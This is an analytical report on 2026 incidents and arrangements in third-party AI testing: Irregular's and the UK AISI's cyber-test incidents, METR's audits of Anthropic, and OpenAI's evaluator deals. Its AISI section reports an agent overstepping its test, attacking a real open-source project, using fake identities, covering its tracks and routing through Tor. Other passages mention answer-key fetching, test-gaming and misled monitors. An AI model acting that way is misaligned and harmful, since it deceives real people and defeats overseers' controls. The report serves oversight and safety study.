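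But none of this defends what happened at Irregular. OpenAI says its tests there were meant to be isolated, and Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was offline. The customers did not know about the risk, so nobody had weighed it against the realism. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that keeping models off the internet during testing was a matter of "basic control measures".

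A compromise is to let the model reach only a short list of approved sites, but that can also fail. ComplexDiscovery describes a test by another firm, Frontier Security, in which the list allowed access to the code-sharing site GitHub for software maintenance. The model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used GitHub to fetch the answer key. No one outside the test was harmed, but the result was worthless.

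According to Semafor's source, Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new process for keeping them contained. Irregular is also preparing a white paper on how to run such tests securely, and OpenAI has said it will take part.

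## The UK AI Security Institute's own testing incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government and has no commercial tie to the companies whose models it tests. In July 2026 it nonetheless had an incident much like Irregular's, in which models acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had put its machines online deliberately, whereas Irregular's were online by mistake.

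### The test and what the agents did

AISI measures models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model acts as an agent, taking many steps by itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the July exercise compared a new range with an existing one by running seven models a total of 122 times. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

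AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing, and AISI described them as common in the field. The agents had no instructions to limit their internet use or avoid deceiving people.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs.

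The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 picked a real open-source project on GitHub, researched its maintainers, and submitted a malicious change. It then created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

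The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. Another agent left public notes on GitHub offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left. The nine runs were therefore not fully independent, which makes 21% an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in general.

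AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own test design. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed for the intended solution and went out of bounds anyway.

### Detection, harm and disclosure

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team soon found the malicious submission, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

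The response was fast, but detection was partly luck. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. An agent that had not needed Tor might have continued longer.

Reading a sample of transcripts would have worked much better here than at Irregular, where the bad runs were a tiny fraction of the total. A random sample of ten of the 43 Mythos 5 transcripts would have had about a 93% chance of including at least one of the nine bad ones. Finding one would still have been too late for the maintainer, since a transcript only shows what an agent has already done.

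In August, AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". By October 23, AISI (2026) was making the stronger claim that no real-world harm had occurred. Both statements seem to leave out the time and trust of the people the agent tried to deceive. AISI acknowledged that some actions had a limited real-world effect, and that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. No technical barrier would have stopped the code, but a human maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

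AISI published its account on August 4, a week after the discovery, and immediately named both developers' models. It had already told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. It also began searching its older tests for similar behaviour, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the search had by then covered about 40,000 transcripts. Unlike Irregular, which waited for its customers to speak first, AISI had no customers to wait for, and this is probably the clearest benefit of its independence in this case.

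### Who accepted the risk

AISI's network settings were as it intended, so the important questions are who approved the risk and whether they had good grounds, rather than who should have checked the settings.

AISI's explanation is that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. In its August post, AISI did not say who had made the judgment or who was responsible for revisiting it.

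AISI had recent reasons to suspend open internet access. On July 21, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the same day, and Anthropic halted its own cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. The first unsanctioned action in AISI's testing came two days later. Cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger, and AISI may not have known about Anthropic's pause, but suspending access for a few weeks would have had few downsides.

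AISI could also have used the fine-grained network controls that, by its own account, it already used in all its other evaluations. It allowed internet access because agents needed to download tools, which does not require the ability to open accounts or send messages. The usual argument that tests should be realistic supports some internet access, but it does not explain why this test had so few limits. The people exposed to the risk, such as the project's maintainer, had no say in it.

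### Replaying the attack

During the original run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. AISI's follow-up to the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether this was a reasonable mistake.

In a long run, an agent eventually produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the software summarizes the work so far and the model continues from the summary. The researchers made such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

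They ran two tests from each version of the summary. In one, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet. In the other, they asked the model direct questions about its target.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Its behaviour did not change, however. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every one of 25 reruns. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

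They then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 reruns. Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three failures, but the prohibition usually stopped the model, whereas facts about the victim made no measurable difference to what it did. This supports Anthropic's requirement that evaluators phrase limits as instructions. However, instructions are not enough for a test on the open internet, because a 12% failure rate is far too high when the targets are real.

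Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were poor. It often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign of a synthetic environment, although that was the actual year. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

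The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and it closely resembles the "biased reasoning" that Anthropic found in the Irregular transcripts. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Other models showed the same inconsistency between words and actions. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the inconsistency.

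### Older and newer models

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and ran eight models through them. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they examined its reasoning for an explanation.

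| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
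| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

OpenAI's rate rose with each newer model. Anthropic's rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell to nearly zero in later models. GPT-5.5's zero rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it saw practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

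Anthropic's newer models may have improved because they have better values or because they are better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer models mentioned this much more often. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more freely than it would have against real people, because it stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

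The study also shows how much a public evaluator can depend on a developer's technology. The simulator was AISI's internal version of Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Anthropic's Opus 5 simulated the outside world and classified the results, including its own. This doesn't seem to have biased the results in Anthropic's favor, since its Mythos 5 had the worst results. But AISI would have trouble detecting any blind spot that Opus 5 shares with the models it judges.

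### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic published its own analysis of the nine Mythos 5 transcripts on October 23, the same day as AISI's study. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That is harsher than Anthropic's July judgment of the Irregular incidents.

The two organisations agree that the internet connection was deliberate, that the actions went beyond the test's scope, and that the model's behaviour was a serious fault in its own right. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagree over whether the newer models showed restraint because they were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated. AISI's caution seems right because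 its own data cannot separate the two explanations.

The agreement between AISI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than agreement between two isolated teams would be, because they shared transcripts and discussed their findings throughout. Each also has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic would like the newer models' restraint to be real, and a fault in the model draws some attention away from AISI's open network. To its credit, AISI has said repeatedly that an evaluation environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

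### The repairs

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On October 1, 2026, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation activity. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, supported the work.

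First, evaluators must now justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default. This change would probably have prevented most of the harm attempted in July if the controls on access had let agents download tools but not post or send anything.

AISI has also introduced real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. How well this works will depend on what the monitor relies on, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's older monitors.

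Finally, AISI has reconsidered how it designs tests. As of August, it planned to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, limit in advance how far the model could go, and check that each task can be solved by the intended route. The last step addresses the faulty prompts.

AISI described all this as a first phase, and it referred only to "most" evaluation activity, not all. METR's outside review was also still to come. AISI had said in August that it intended to have METR examine the incident, and in October it was sharing the transcripts for that purpose.

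Meanwhile, the models have become more capable. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported on December 2 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Cyber testing has evidently resumed, and the newer models are more likely than earlier ones to find any gap in the new controls.

The quality of AISI's repairs matters to other evaluators because AISI gives away its sandboxing software and, since June 2026, has also given away parts of the system it runs evaluations on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits across the globe have adopted its tools. A flaw in that software could therefore affect many testers at once. In July the sandbox held, and no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. The mistake was in deciding what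 to let through the sandbox, and other evaluators who use the same software still have to make that decision for themselves.

### Who reviews a state evaluator

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the National Cyber Security Centre's help, though useful, amounts to the state checking itself. METR is independent of the government, but AISI invited it and negotiated the scope of the review with it. METR can embarrass AISI but cannot force it to change anything.

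The developers have more leverage than AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, although Dunton (2026) calls it a "watchdog" in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

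Refusing access is a poor way to hold an evaluator to account. A developer can refuse because the evaluator was careless with a test network or because it published something unwelcome, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. AISI therefore has a weaker version of the problem that paid evaluators have, since it depends on developers for access to their models, though not for money.

The people the agents targeted have the least influence, and they learned of the test only because AISI and GitHub told them. The Record noted that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards, which are no easier to answer when the tester is a government body. METR's review may establish what went wrong in July, but it doesn't give anyone outside AISI a say before the next risky test.

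## METR's assessments inside Anthropic

Before AISI invited METR to examine its July incident, METR had spent most of a year checking Anthropic's claims about the dangers of its models. Anthropic makes these claims in risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reads a fuller version of a report than the public gets, asks for more evidence, and publishes its opinion of the argument. This is closer to an audit than an evaluation, although the nearest thing to a standard to audit against is Anthropic's own policy.

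In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's latest public report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Reviews of the risk reports

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, came out in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of "sabotage", meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions, so METR could see what was withheld from the public.

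In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the full review (METR, 2026), METR's evidence included both five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic sent a revised text on March 3, and METR published a separate review of each version.

METR's May 2026 review was much harsher. It dealt with "automated R&D", the possibility that AI takes over the research and development that produces new technology, including better AI. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR replied that the survey was too small and poorly framed, that its questions were too coarse, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

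METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. A reader who looked only at METR's verdict would have missed that it rejected Anthropic's case for the conclusion.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. METR saw some of this material through other collaborations, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep it out of the public report.

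METR also pointed out that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of that research. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning, and addressed the question directly in its own assessment that autumn.

METR also tested Anthropic's defences, as well as reading its documents. According to METR's *Updates*, in an exercise published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with only a published report could not have found them.

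### How the terms changed

METR's earlier agreements with AI companies required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval, so a company could block a report. In the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models but had no right to approve the joint report.

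Participants could leave silently, for any reason, before approving the release of their private information, so readers could see the four that remained but not whether a fifth had left. METR disclosed other compromises. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

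On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

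| | Risk report reviews, from October 2025 | Four-company pilot, February–March 2026 | Research speed-up assessment, August–October 2026 | Embedded team, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Unredacted drafts, some internal evidence, answers to questions | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning; private information on their use and monitoring | A private risk report, scores of unreleased models, training metrics, staff interviews | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk team |
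| Who paid | METR's donors | METR's donors | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free use of its models | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace |
| Company veto | Companies had to approve certain evaluation reports | None over the joint report, but a company could withdraw silently | None over METR's conclusions | None |
| Company's redaction right | Anthropic withheld passages and internal data | Any non-public information | Any non-public information | Certain sensitive findings |
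| METR's right to disclose redactions | METR commented on specific redactions if Anthropic asked | METR noted only redactions it thought highly relevant | Yes, including whether findings depended on them | METR's October policy calls for it |

The right in the last row is important because it prevents Anthropic from redacting evidence secretly. Under its policy of October 14, METR may disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

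The embedded arrangement began only two weeks before METR finished the assessment it published in November, so most of the work took place under an earlier arrangement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests under that earlier arrangement. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so in that one respect it had less access than in the spring pilot.

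### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also examined internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. (Training compute is the computing power that goes into making a model.)

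Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that software can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR could publish only one part of the evidence, a trend in benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group, designed an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

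The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic made about thirteen months of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year, while 2.9 would mean almost three years of progress. The benchmark trend alone is therefore consistent with either a negligible acceleration or a large one.

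Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Inside access improved this part of the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in pace. Scores from newer, unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. METR could also date each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, even if the company never released it.

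### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before. It thought causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal at first, in late 2025. By October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called this a guess with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. In interviews, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

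In informal Slack emoji polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers a calculation that reconciles this figure with a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

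The calculation starts from the premise that models improve through better methods and through more training compute. Suppose better methods supply a share *s* of normal growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must then improve

1 + 1/*s*

times as fast. If *s* is between a half and two-thirds, the answer is between 2.5 and 3, which is Cotra's figure. Cotra widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

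Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in progress, or roughly four to nine times. The requirement rises further as the easy discoveries run out, and Cotra estimates it at about ten times.

This makes the poll result more plausible but does little to confirm it. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and weighting labour differently would change it a lot. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, as METR had told Anthropic in May.

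*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no "bottlenecks", such as shortages of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. If nothing slows the process, faster research produces better models, which speed up research again. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

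### What Anthropic removed

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because, Anthropic said, the material could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

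The redactions cover the parts of METR's reasoning that a reader would most want to check. Mowshowitz notes that they include the analysis of bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that they include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. The public therefore has a fairly detailed account of the benchmark trend, a trend compatible with almost no acceleration, but little of the evidence that led METR to settle on a doubling.

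METR acknowledged that the redactions leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert who read the same material might reach a different conclusion, as some of METR's own team did.

Experts without inside access have little evidence to work from. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer Anthropic's speed-up from the company's public statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagreed with the argument. Kwa's estimate is also of researchers' productivity, not of how fast the models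 improve.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to speed up. His agreement is some evidence that METR did not misread the data, but it can't replace an independent check because he represents the company under review.

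### Two versions of the August report

The clearest benefit of METR's access came from comparing two versions of the same document. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observed that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low" but was noticeably less confident than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

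The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below a factor of 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR also calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". Chan and Huamani quote its judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

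The public sentence was defensible as Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because it presented an uncertain estimate close to a boundary as a definite statement of which side the company was on. Readers could not have known this without the private version.

The boundary matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, refers to it. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

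METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its "early warning threshold". Cotra went further and read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which Cotra quotes, said the company "may imminently meet" what is evidently the same threshold.

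METR's more cautious wording seems right. Its estimate concerns well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall progress. The policy also uses the fastest earlier period as its baseline, and Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would inflate METR's ratio. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in the rate of progress from 1 to 2, AI alone brought the rate to about 1.8. That figure would not rule out a crossing, because the policy requires only a plausible attribution, but it shows that the call is close.

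Under the policy, Anthropic makes these judgment calls, because the test is what the company itself observes or expects. METR can disagree publicly, but it has no power to declare the threshold crossed.

### Anthropic's case for confidentiality

Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic aims for the evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

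This argument is reasonable, and unusually strong for this subject, because an account of exactly how AI speeds up research at Anthropic would help anyone who wanted to do the same, and the spread of such methods is part of the danger METR was assessing. Outside access also carries a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

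But in November the public got the conclusions without most of the evidence. The same redactions also protect Anthropic's competitive position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive shaped them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. It is not obvious how that affected its incentives, since rapid progress may attract investors but alarm regulators.

Lawmakers or another evaluator could read the full report without releasing it and give a second opinion on whether METR's judgment seemed fair. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them.

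### What counts as independent

In its October announcement, Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise in testing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can mislead. It also asks that evaluators be independent, meaning they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR comfortably meets the financial part. Donations fund it, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, a benefit in kind that METR used mostly for data analysis. METR's operational independence is harder to establish, because it can do this kind of work only as long as Anthropic gives it access. Any embedded evaluator without legal powers has the same problem.

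Other evaluators will test the criteria further. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture, among other things, helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading AI supplier. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

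### The critics' case

SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay appeared in September, after Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard.

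The November reports are the best evidence against this objection. Two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR publicly contradicted a statement in the company's risk report on a matter that Anthropic's own policy treats as important. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. Social ties could still affect smaller decisions that nobody outside sees, such as which redactions to contest, and METR admitted after the spring pilot that its relationships had influenced decisions of this kind.

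The objection about staffing has some force. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, on a question that Anthropic's own researchers could not agree on. Six embedded staff are an improvement, but they still have to cover the safety of a whole company. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. (Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.) No one without the same access can repeat METR's central judgment from November.

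Gyges is most persuasive on authority. A bank's supervisor has the power of the state and the bank can't dismiss it, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. METR has some protection because ending it would be embarrassing, particularly after such public commitments, but embarrassment deters a company least when it has something worse to hide.

### The inquiry into the Irregular incidents

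Anthropic also asked METR to investigate the Irregular incidents. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic to find the fourth incident.

As of early December 2026, METR did not appear to have published any findings on these incidents. It had released a brief investigation of a different case, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. In July it had published a guide to such investigations, covering the questions they should answer, the access they might require, and how investigators should share the results.

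No outside body has published a check of Anthropic's revised explanation, which partly blames the models. METR is well placed to check it, but is now busy reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, staffing the embedded team, and preparing to examine AISI's incident.

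## OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken out of their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR published a brief outside investigation on August 26. Such an investigation comes after the harm and depends largely on what the company agrees to share.

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on considerably narrower terms. By early December, one of the four was publicly arguing with OpenAI about how narrow the terms were.

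### OpenAI's guidance before the breach

In May 2026, two months before the disclosure, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, its guidance for outside evaluators. OpenAI wants each report to state what kind of claim the test supports, because different claims need different set-ups. To find the most a model can do, an evaluator should give it the best tools and software a capable user would have. To compare two models, an evaluator should hold the tools and budget fixed, even though this may understate what both can do. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount.

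The number of tokens (small chunks of text) that a model may read and write during a test can greatly affect its score. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on a cyber range, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI says that evaluators should report a score that is still rising at the budget limit as a lower bound.

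It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. At $50 per attempt, an attacker who can keep trying would pay about $2,500 on average for a working result from a model that succeeds 2% of the time, even though that success rate makes the model look weak.

Evaluators should also check whether a score measures what it seems to measure. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when those successes were excluded.

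Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. It led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be holding back. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

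This is good advice, and much of it makes OpenAI's models look more dangerous. But it addresses whether a score is valid and doesn't discuss how to contain a test. For instance, OpenAI warns about unsolvable tasks because they produce unfairly low scores. In the incidents at Irregular and AISI, such tasks also pushed models to look for solutions outside the exercise. In a footnote, OpenAI set aside the question of how outsiders should assess misalignment, which became the main subject of the November agreements.

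### Whether testing the finished model could have caught the problem

On September 29, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for putting evaluators inside the labs. Outside tests had often used only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the company is about to release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

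A test just before release can't prevent a model from doing damage months earlier. But that doesn't mean evaluators need to work inside the company, because they could test earlier checkpoints remotely. To some extent they already did. OpenAI said in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates.

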